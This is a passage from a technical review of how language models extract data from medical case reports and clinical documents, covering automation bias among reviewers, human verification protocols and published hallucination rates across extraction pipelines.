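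Hiding only the doubtful answers takes less work than hiding them all. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians who made diagnoses alone, with AI advice, or with a system that withheld its advice when uncertain. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were 63% accurate alone, 53% with the advice and 62% when the system could withhold it. According to the paper's full title, withholding advice also increased false negatives, meaning clinicians missed more conditions. An extraction project could hide the model's answer for every flagged field and ask the reviewer to fill it in. The field should display "answer from the text", because a reviewer could mistake a blank for a finding that nothing is there.

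Showing the supporting passage makes checking easier, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias grows when checking is difficult. But the same review reports that explanations don't reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A real quotation could have the same effect. If "Ceruloplasmin was low" appears next to "Wilson disease", it looks like evidence, and a reviewer can easily forget that the case report never states the diagnosis.

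Doctors don't always defer to a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But they could question the patient, whereas someone reviewing a case report has only the text, and may not read all of it if the table of extracted data already looks complete.

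### What doctors catch in AI-written text

The trial that Yesil describes is the most useful for extraction because it separates types of error. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. The errors were the model's own, not planted by researchers.

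Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 unsupported additions and wrong expansions remained. The 95% Wilson intervals are 61–93% for the share of unsupported additions caught and 13–48% for the share of wrong expansions caught. The samples are small, but chance would not easily explain such a large difference. Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records to be seriously consequential.

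Additions may be easier to spot because the doctor knows what happened during the visit, while a spelled-out abbreviation looks like routine rewording. If so, the 82% for additions probably overstates how many would be caught in case reports, whose reviewers have never met the patient. The 27% for abbreviations suggests that a hurried reviewer could easily accept a mix-up like the one over "GDS" in *Dementia-R1*. It is safer for the model to copy abbreviations unchanged and for a person to approve each expansion with the original sentence in view.

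A second, more senior reader can find errors that the first left in. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's) reports that residents (doctors in specialist training) edited a smaller share of AI-generated hospital summaries, but senior physicians then flagged more inaccuracies in those drafts. The hospital has since linked every fact in a summary to its source.

Drafted replies to patients show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated error checker on 1,570 drafts. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Drafts containing another patient's data were less common among the used ones, but drafts that missed a need for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common, a difference of only one or two of the 132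 messages. The study compared only drafts, so it doesn't show whether clinicians corrected the errors before sending.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. In a South Korean study summarised in JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes themselves and also edited a model's drafts. On a five-point scale for completeness, the edited drafts scored 4.23, compared with 4.03 for the notes the physicians wrote themselves and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians had apparently cut information that the raters wanted to keep. Deleting a correct value from an extraction creates an omission, so reviewers should have to give a reason for every deletion.

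A reviewer who finds a wrong dose should change that field by hand, because asking the model to redo the record could alter fields that the reviewer has already approved. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft, or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

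Knowing where errors tend to occur can help a reviewer decide what to look for in each part of a case report. In the emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues examined, invented content was most common in the plan for further care, and omissions were most common in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. This suggests checking treatment and follow-up mainly for additions, and the history and examination mainly for missing findings. The summaries came from older models, so a project should check whether its own pilot shows the same pattern.

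Doctors' impressions are a poor measure of how much time AI saves. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the time saved in a pilot of AI-drafted summaries was modest compared with how much easier the work felt. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across studies of drafted replies, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes from 146,000 conversations that errors may cancel out the time saved. A project should log the minutes spent on each report.

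### AI extraction with human verification

Researchers have tested this combination mostly in systematic reviews, which collect data from clinical trials. The largest comparison, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), ran inside six ongoing reviews. It compared two parallel groups, one in which a person verified what a version of Claude had extracted and one in which people did all the extraction. Adjudicators judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. The published description doesn't mention randomisation.

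The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives results for 9,341 data elements from 63 studies:

| | AI plus human check | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect extractions | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Most frequent error | missed data | missed data |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Its precision was 98.9% and its recall 89.4%, so the verified tables contained few false values but lacked about a tenth of the data. If precision counted every wrong entry, at most about 1.1% of the recorded values could have been fabricated. Reviewers seem to catch false values much better than omissions, as one would expect if they concentrate on the filled cells. The oldest of the three Claude versions dates from 2023, and newer models may leave fewer gaps.

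*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a randomised comparison, but with only two researchers. Each did 360 extraction tasks from 90 trial publications and had the output of a model called LEADS for half of the tasks. Accuracy was 85% with the model and 80% without it, and the average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds. If each task counted once as right or wrong, a five-point gap between two groups of 360 could be due to chance. The 27% time saving is also specific to these two people.

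*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports a bigger time saving. Extraction took 4.5 minutes per article with the model alone, 64.5 minutes with human verification and about 240 minutes by hand. Verification accounted for nearly all of the 64.5 minutes, so a faster model would make little difference. A screen that takes the reviewer straight to the right sentence might save a good deal of time.

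In a product announcement, the company Elicit reports a randomised trial in which its extraction tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0% over 5,100 data points, the same as experienced human reviewers. The trial compared the tool with people, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy improves when a person checks the tool's output.

The number of errors left for the reviewer to find varies a lot. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, the AI got 73% of the data right on average. About 13% was incorrect, 5% incomplete and 8% missing. For patient characteristics, which make up most of a case report, 18% was missing and 9% incorrect. A reviewer who checked only the values the AI had filled in could not have found the missing 18%.

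None of these studies extracted data from case reports. Trial reports describe groups of patients in a fairly standard way and include most of the data a systematic review needs. Case reports omit more of this information, but they are short enough for a reviewer to read in full. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Who should do the reviewing

Most checks need careful reading more than specialist knowledge. A trained student can see that the constructed case doesn't mention the eyes. A specialist might be slower to object to corneal rings in the extracted data, because they would expect them in this patient. The student needs a written list of permitted inferences and some practice on reports with agreed answers.

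Reviewers need medical training when the wording is technical. A general physician will know that metformin treats diabetes and that a prescription is not a stated diagnosis, but it may take a specialist to decide whether "K-F rings" and "copper deposits at the corneal margin" are the same finding, or whether two ceruloplasmin results come from comparable tests. The specialist's time is best spent on these questions and on disputes between other reviewers.

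Less experienced reviewers also need more protection from the model's answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. In the experiment on withheld advice, wrong advice cut physicians' accuracy from 64% to 58% and cut the accuracy of advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, from 68% to 45%. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for the 45% is 22% to 70%), so they only suggest a difference. A student reviewer should fill in the important fields before seeing what the model wrote.

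Experts also make errors. Gartlehner reports in *AI data extraction* that Claude's output exposed 21 minor errors in a human reference standard of 160 data elements, or 13%. In one case, one extraction gave a standard deviation of 1.1 and the other gave 11.1. In the German study of multiple sclerosis letters, the neurology specialists made more true errors than the models' majority vote. A reviewer's correction therefore shouldn't become final merely because a doctor made it.

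### Model error or ambiguous text

Careful experts often disagree, as the two CaseReportBench specialists did over patients' histories. In the comparison of AI-assisted and human-only extraction, the two methods agreed on 77.2% of the data elements and differed on 22.8%. Their error rates were 9% and 11%. If all these rates have the same denominator, errors could explain at most 20 percentage points of the difference, and both answers would be acceptable in at least some of the cases where the methods differed.

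To tell whether the model made an error or the text is ambiguous, two people should each fill in the disputed field using only the case report and the written rule, without seeing the model's answer. If they agree on an answer that differs from the model's, the model is wrong. If they disagree, a third person reads the passage and decides whether one of them made a mistake, the rule is unclear, or the text supports more than one reading. If both agree with the model, the original correction was wrong.

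Reviewers could disagree even about the constructed case. The fever field records whether the patient had a fever "during this illness, before treatment", but "She denied fever" describes her at presentation. One reviewer will answer "absent", while another may choose "not reported" because a fever could have started between presentation and the first dose of penicillamine. Adding a sentence to the field's definition would resolve this, for example that a denial at presentation counts as "absent" unless the text later mentions a fever. Counting the case as a model error would lead the team to change a prompt that was working.

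Cases where the text is ambiguous and the right answer is "unclear" belong in a separate count. Counting them as errors makes the model look less accurate than it is, and leaving them out makes the collection of reports look easier than it was.

### A review protocol for the constructed case

The following protocol is a proposal based on these findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses the ten-field schema and assumes that one model has processed a batch of 500 case reports with the same prompt.

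1. Before the main review, two people check 200 randomly chosen filled values that passed the automatic checks, two from each of 100 reports. They check a separate sample of 200 empty fields for omissions.
2. If six or more of the filled values have no support in the text, the whole batch goes back. Otherwise, the main review starts.
3. For each report, a trained reviewer sees the full text and six questions, without the model's answers. These are the fields to check every time: `fever`, `patient_liver_failure`, `kf_rings`, `ceruloplasmin_value`, `diagnosis` and `penicillamine_dose`.
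4. After the reviewer has saved those answers, the screen shows the model's complete record beside the text, including empty fields. Each value links to its passage in the full report. The reviewer then checks the other four fields.
5. A specialist settles the differences. The specialist sees both answers in random order, without knowing which is the model's.

If the model had produced the flawed extraction, the review would record these errors:

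| Field | Model | Reviewer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fever` | not reported | absent | omission |
| `patient_liver_failure` | present | not reported | misattributed value |
| `kf_rings` | present | not reported | fabricated value |
| `ceruloplasmin_value` | 12 | null | fabricated value |
| `diagnosis` | Wilson disease | not reported | unsupported inference |
| `penicillamine_dose` | 250 mg four times daily | not reported | fabricated value |
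| `relatives`, brother's diagnosis | Wilson disease | not reported | unsupported inference |

The project should keep the model's original answer, the reviewer's first answer, the final answer, the sentence that decided it, the type of error, the reviewer's name and the time taken. Yesil recommends comparing unedited output with final records because a count of edits does not measure the errors that remain.

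The limit of six in step 2 is a compromise. The rule wrongly returns about 2% of batches in which 1% of the filled values are unsupported, and it returns about 94% of batches in which 5% are unsupported. These figures are less exact when errors cluster in the same reports. Teams that need cleaner data can choose a lower limit and accept more reruns. They should also set a limit for omissions, based on how much missing data the analysis can tolerate.

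Repeated errors of the same kind need a stricter rule than isolated errors. If the model marks rings as "present" in two of the first 20 reports when the text never mentions them, it is probably filling that field from background knowledge. The team should stop, correct the question or prompt, and rerun the field for all 500 reports, even if the batch as a whole passed.

The expert needs a new random sample to check after every rerun. When Gartlehner repeated an extraction four weeks later with the same prompts, the error rate was similar (3.1%, compared with 3.7% the first time), but the errors affected different variables in all but one instance. Rechecking only the values that were wrong before would miss almost all the new errors.

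The reviewers need testing too. The team can plant 20 known errors in the records, including omissions, and tell the reviewers that some exist but not where. If the reviewers find 15, their detection rate is about 75%, with a 95% interval of 53–89%. If they also found 30 real errors, there were probably about 40 in total, and about ten remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so the planted errors should include a relative's illness recorded as the patient's, a wrongly expanded abbreviation and a denied symptom entered as "not reported". The program must log every planted error and restore the original values before anyone analyses the data.

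## How complete pipelines have performed

Some pipelines that combine several safeguards produce very few fabricated values. For example, doctors labelled only 14 items (0.1%) as fabrications in the hospital data that Schwethelm and colleagues extracted. But most of the evidence comes from hospital documents, and few studies measured how often the model filled in fields when the text didn't contain the information. None of the teams switched off one safeguard at a time in a complete pipeline and counted the fabricated values.

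### Published case reports

Very little of the evidence concerns published case reports. The main human checks for unsupported content cover 400 titles in CaseReportCollective, 100 abstracts in the sarcoma study, five reports in CaseReportBench and ten full-text reports on sepsis.

There is also one check of whole cases. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a system that drafts reports on rare diseases. To build its test set, at least two reviewers compared the facts extracted from each of 632 published case reports with the source, and they rejected 30 cases (4.75%) for poor fidelity. One verdict covers a whole report, so the figure doesn't show how many individual facts were wrong. A case may have failed because of one serious error, or passed with several small ones. (CaseReportCollective's error figure for titles is also 4.75%, by coincidence.)

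Noroozizadeh and Weiss, whose rules for recording times were described earlier, collected the sepsis reports. They searched 1.5 million open-access articles for phrases typical of case reports and used language models to pick out 2,139 reports of patients with sepsis. They used other models to list every clinical finding with its time in hours from admission. The safeguards were all in the prompt: an instruction to copy the report's wording where possible, a worked example and a required two-column table.

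Noroozizadeh and Weiss looked for invented findings in the output of two models on ten case reports. The models, Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), listed 1,517 findings in total. A program matched 1,352 of them to words in the reports, and manual review of the other 165 found none that were invented. By the rule of three, the true rate of invented findings could still be as high as about 0.2% if the findings were independent. But they came from only ten reports, so the models could invent a finding for as many as 26% of all reports.

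The program's test was also lenient because, like the token set ratio in CaseReportCollective, it ignored word order. It would accept "low ALT" for the constructed patient, although her ALT was high. Only unmatched findings went to manual review, so the result mainly rules out findings that use words the report doesn't contain.

The times are a bigger problem. Every finding needs one, and there is no "not reported" option. If the report doesn't give a time, the model's instructions are to estimate it from its own knowledge and the surrounding events. For the constructed patient, the model would have to make up an hour for the first dose of penicillamine. The audit didn't cover times, and the finished table doesn't distinguish estimated times from reported ones, which matters to anyone studying how fast sepsis develops.

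Models also get times wrong when the report gives the timing indirectly. One patient died around six months after his lymphoma diagnosis. His death was listed at 4,383 hours in the human annotation, but at 1,440 hours, or two months, in Llama 3.3's output. According to Noroozizadeh and Weiss, the main type of error in this task is assigning the wrong time to a real finding.

When only the worked example was removed from the prompt, Llama 3.3 recovered 64% of the findings that clinicians had marked in 40 reports, compared with 76% for the full prompt. Separately removing the instruction to act as a physician or the rule for splitting joined findings changed the figure by at most one percentage point. The example clearly reduced omissions, but its effect on fabrication is unknown because the score counts only the clinicians' findings and doesn't fall when a model invents others.

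The audit for invented findings didn't include GPT-5 (August 2025), the model that recovered the most marked findings. In a separate test on five reports, two clinicians agreed on only 68% of findings, so some of the disagreement between models and clinicians probably comes from different ideas of what counts as a finding.

The selection of reports is another source of error. GPT-4o and another model classified whether the patients in 100 of the reports had sepsis, and their labels matched only 84% of the time.

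### Drug-safety narratives

Drug companies collect short narratives about patients who may have had a side effect. These resemble case reports, but they are often incomplete and nobody edits them for publication. Few researchers have studied how to stop models from inventing details when extracting data from these narratives. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* lists only six studies in its group on guardrails, documentation and other supporting systems.

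Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) published one of the most detailed evaluations, *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*. They trained mT5, a 2020 model, to turn Japanese reports to the drug company GSK into English narratives. Experts judged only 73 of 210 narratives (35%) clinically accurate. In 60%, the drug's name or other information about it was wrong, and 49% contained at least a little safety information that wasn't in the source. Some of these errors may come from the training data, because experts also judged only 60% of the existing human translations correct.

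Results from such an old model are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. But the study also gives a reason to be wary of small samples. In a pilot, 16 of 20 translations were acceptable, so a team that had stopped there would have had a much better impression of the model. The pilot used a different criterion, though, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

The three automatic checks are more relevant today:

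- **Drug names.** A program looks for known drug names in the source and the output, and flags any that appear in only one of them. In 20 randomly chosen cases, it caught every drug name the model had invented, but it missed some misspellings. For the constructed patient, it would catch an invented prescription for zinc, but not an invented dose of penicillamine.
- **Uncertain words.** Another program highlights words that the model was unsure about. Surprisingly, narratives with more uncertainty were more often accurate, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A project shouldn't use such a score to decide which records a reviewer can skip unless it has tested the score on its own data.
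- **Unusual documents.** The last check compares each new document with the training reports, to keep out texts that aren't safety reports. It ranked an unrelated document as more unusual than a real report about 80% of the time.

Hakim and colleagues tested each check separately, so the result for invented drug names can be credited to the name check. But the 35% figure is for the narratives before any of the checks, and the study doesn't give one for afterwards.

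### Hospital documents

Hospital documents provide only indirect evidence because they differ from case reports in style and purpose. They also often describe common diseases, for which a model's background knowledge is more likely to be right.

HeLIX, a protocol for extracting data about liver patients, has one of the lowest published error rates. It requires the model to write out its clinical reasoning, follow a schema and verify its evidence. *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* (June 2026) tested the protocol with Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) on 50 simulated discharge summaries with 45 variables each, and compared the output with answers that human reviewers had agreed on. Of the 2,250 values, 99.24% were correct, which leaves about 17 errors. Two of the values were hallucinations.

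Two errors could have affected treatment. Both named the wrong cause in a patient whose disease had several contributing causes.

The false-fill rate could be higher than the overall hallucination rate of 0.09%. If 10% of the fields had no answer and both hallucinations were among them, it would be 0.9%. Simulated summaries may also be easier to extract from than real ones, since their writers can make sure to include the important information.

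Schwethelm and colleagues used real notes and far more of them, 300,720 discharge summaries in total. Their pipeline divides each summary into sections and uses fixed rules to extract data from the simplest ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) processes the more complicated sections with an enforced schema, and a validator rejects faulty output. The run cost €1,895, less than a cent per summary.

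Besides the 14 fabrications, the doctors recorded 157 wrong attributes or categories, such as a single dose entered as a daily one. They labelled another 992 items ambiguous, 939 of them in the two medication lists, where the notes often didn't give a drug's strength. The published accuracy figures exclude all 992.

Schwethelm and colleagues also report that every rule they added to the prompt made the models more likely to overcomplicate simple cases and apply exceptions where they didn't belong. For predictable errors, such as malformed dates and impossible values, correcting the output with a program was more reliable than adding very specific instructions. These observations come from their practical experience, and they don't give figures for them.

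*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes using Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) to extract up to 61 items per patient from German notes on prostate cancer. The prompt contained five examples and a default value for missing information, and each answer was the majority result of five runs. For the ten test patients, 83.8% of the 395 items matched the reference. Routine entries by hospital staff were more accurate. A medical physicist corrected about 7.5% of them before they served as the reference, so those errors don't explain the model's mismatches.

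The reference had no value for about 10% of the test items, and the model filled in just over half of these. Results from the development set suggest that this rate overstates how often the model fabricated values. For 24 patients in that set, the model supplied a fitness score date that was missing from the database. The team reread the notes and found the date for 23 of them. The model's date was correct in 14 cases, so most of these apparent fabrications were correct values that staff had left out.

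One of the 24 dates was 1 January 1901, the default for a missing date, but the comparison counted it as a date the model had supplied. An analyst could make the same mistake, so an empty value such as null is safer than a code that looks like real data. Another date, in the test set, was "12–19–2019", which a validator would have caught because it doesn't exist in the study's day-month-year format.

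In *Integrating GPT-4o Into Data Mining in Neurosurgery*, Almeida Sales, Beck and Grauvogel tested GPT-4o (May 2024) on records from ten patients with a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve. The model extracted 17 variables from four German documents per patient. Two neurosurgeons extracted the same data without seeing the model's answers, and a third settled disagreements. The model's dates, diagnoses and tumour grades were all correct, but it correctly extracted complications during surgery and new deficits afterwards for only five of the ten patients.

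The team then defined these two variables more precisely. For example, a complication now meant damage to major blood vessels or nerves. Accuracy rose to 90–100% in most cases, which suggests the original questions were unclear. However, the team measured the improvement on the same ten patients it had used to revise the prompt, so the result may not hold for other patients.

The study was also a weak test of fabrication. It excluded patients with a missing document, so there were probably few gaps to fill. The prompt used "n/a" both for missing information and for details that didn't apply, such as the type of complication in a patient who had none. An analyst can't tell which meaning was intended. The team also uploaded all ten patients in one file, which creates a risk that the model will assign one patient's details to another.

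In *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-32B (October 2025) on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports. Their prompt combined general rules with a description of each field. A schema determined the output format, and all of the output was valid. Compared with a manually compiled database, accuracy ranged from 78.1% for tumour size to 99.5% for sex. More than 11% of the sizes were off by over 10 mm, possibly because pathology reports often contain several measurements and the model picked the wrong one. Running the model three times gave very similar results.

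These accuracy figures exclude every report for which the database had no value, so they don't cover false fills. The database had no T stage, a measure of how large or extensive the main tumour is, for 1,136 patients. The model supplied one for 713 of them. Posta and colleagues present these as candidate values that people had missed, and some probably are, as with the dates in the prostate cancer study. But some of the patients had brain or pituitary tumours, which doctors don't normally give a T stage, so some of the blanks were probably correct. If all 713 values were false, they would make up about 43% of the T stages in the finished table. Someone would have to check a sample against the reports to estimate how many are false.

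### Why the thrombectomy rates aren't comparable

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25%, which look alarming next to these figures. The rates come from four 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team trained them on 1,900 German reports about the removal of clots from brain arteries and tested them on another 100. Each model had to use the detailed findings to write the short conclusion that a radiologist would normally add.

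In this summarising task, the model decides what to include and has no list of fields in which it can answer "not reported". The prompt emphasised a score for restored blood flow, but only 83 of the 100 test reports included that score in their findings. The radiologists' conclusions can also contain judgements based on the images, so training on these conclusions may teach a model to write things that aren't in the findings. A summary contains many statements, so a rate based on 100 summaries can't be converted into a rate per field.

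Even so, two of its results are relevant to extraction. In one example, the findings described a small bleed during the procedure, but all the models wrote that there had been no complications. In a table, this invented denial would appear as "absent" and could easily go unnoticed. Gemma 2 also reported the number of attempts needed to remove the clot in more summaries than Mistral did, but gave fewer correct answers (23 of 56, compared with 29 of 38).

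### What the results can be credited to

The table compares the main studies. The years are those in which the models came out.

| Study and documents | Model | Safeguards | Reference | Result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noroozizadeh and Weiss, sepsis case reports | Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 (2024–25) | copying rule, worked example | word matching, then manual review | 0 of 1,517 findings invented | invented times |
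| Hakim and colleagues, drug-safety narratives | mT5 (2020) | three automatic checks | drug-safety experts | 35% accurate before the checks | accuracy after the checks |
| HeLIX, simulated liver summaries | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | reasoning, schema, evidence check | agreed manual answers | 2 of 2,250 values invented | performance on real notes |
| Schwethelm and colleagues, discharge summaries | Gemini Flash models (2025–26) | fixed rules, schema, validator | three doctors | 0.1% fabricated, 1.7% omitted | false-fill rate |
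| Radiation oncology study, prostate cancer notes | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | default value, examples, vote of five runs | corrected study database | 83.8% match | confirmed fabrications in the test |
| Almeida Sales and colleagues, neurosurgery documents | GPT-4o (2024) | "n/a" option, clearer definitions | neurosurgeons | 50% on two key fields, mostly 90–100% after revision | performance on new patients |
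| Posta and colleagues, pathology reports | Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | schema, field descriptions | manual database | 78.1–99.5% by field | accuracy where the database was blank |
| Thrombectomy study, procedure reports | four small models (2024) | training on similar reports | radiologists | 23–25% hallucinations | extraction into fields |

None of these studies used a leading model of late 2026, and no published test of a complete medical extraction pipeline on those models seems to exist yet. The results for mT5, GPT-4o and the small Llama models are best read as a record of past performance, because newer models may well make fewer errors and these results can't show how many fewer.

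The low error rates also can't be credited to a particular safeguard. HeLIX combined written reasoning, a schema and an evidence check, and produced two hallucinations. The safeguards prevented half of the hallucinations if Gemini 3 Pro would have produced four with a simple request, and almost all of them if it would have produced 200. The team would have had to run the model without the safeguards to measure their combined effect, and with each one removed in turn to find out which of them mattered.

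In most of these studies, experts wrote the reference answers or scored the output, but didn't correct the extracted table. The low rates therefore describe the data before correction, so expert review can't explain them either. The trials of human verification measured the effect of correction, but they used reports of clinical trials, not case reports.

Several teams changed one thing at a time, but their comparisons don't isolate the effect on fabrication. In the prostate cancer study, replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one lowered agreement with the reference in the test from 83.8% to 80%, partly because the larger model filled in more items that the reference left blank. Posta and colleagues varied only the randomness of the model's output. *Who labels best?* compared fixed rules, language models and a combination of the two on CT reports about blood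 clots in the lungs. The combination, which tried the rules first, did best, but all the reports followed one hospital network's template, which makes fixed rules work unusually well.

Removing one safeguard at a time can also be misleading. Suppose a model without safeguards invents 100 values, and a prompt rule would prevent the same 80 that a quotation check would catch. Twenty invented values remain whether the team uses both safeguards or only one, so after removing each in turn, the team might conclude that neither is necessary. But removing both would bring back all 100. The team therefore needs to test the model with both safeguards, with each one alone, and with neither.

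The team needs to run the model only twice, once with the prompt rule and once without it, because the quotation check runs after the model has answered. The team can save the first answers from each run, before any retries, and apply the check to both sets. A person then has to compare the filled values with the case reports only once for each set. To measure the effect of retries, the team would also need to save and check the later answers.
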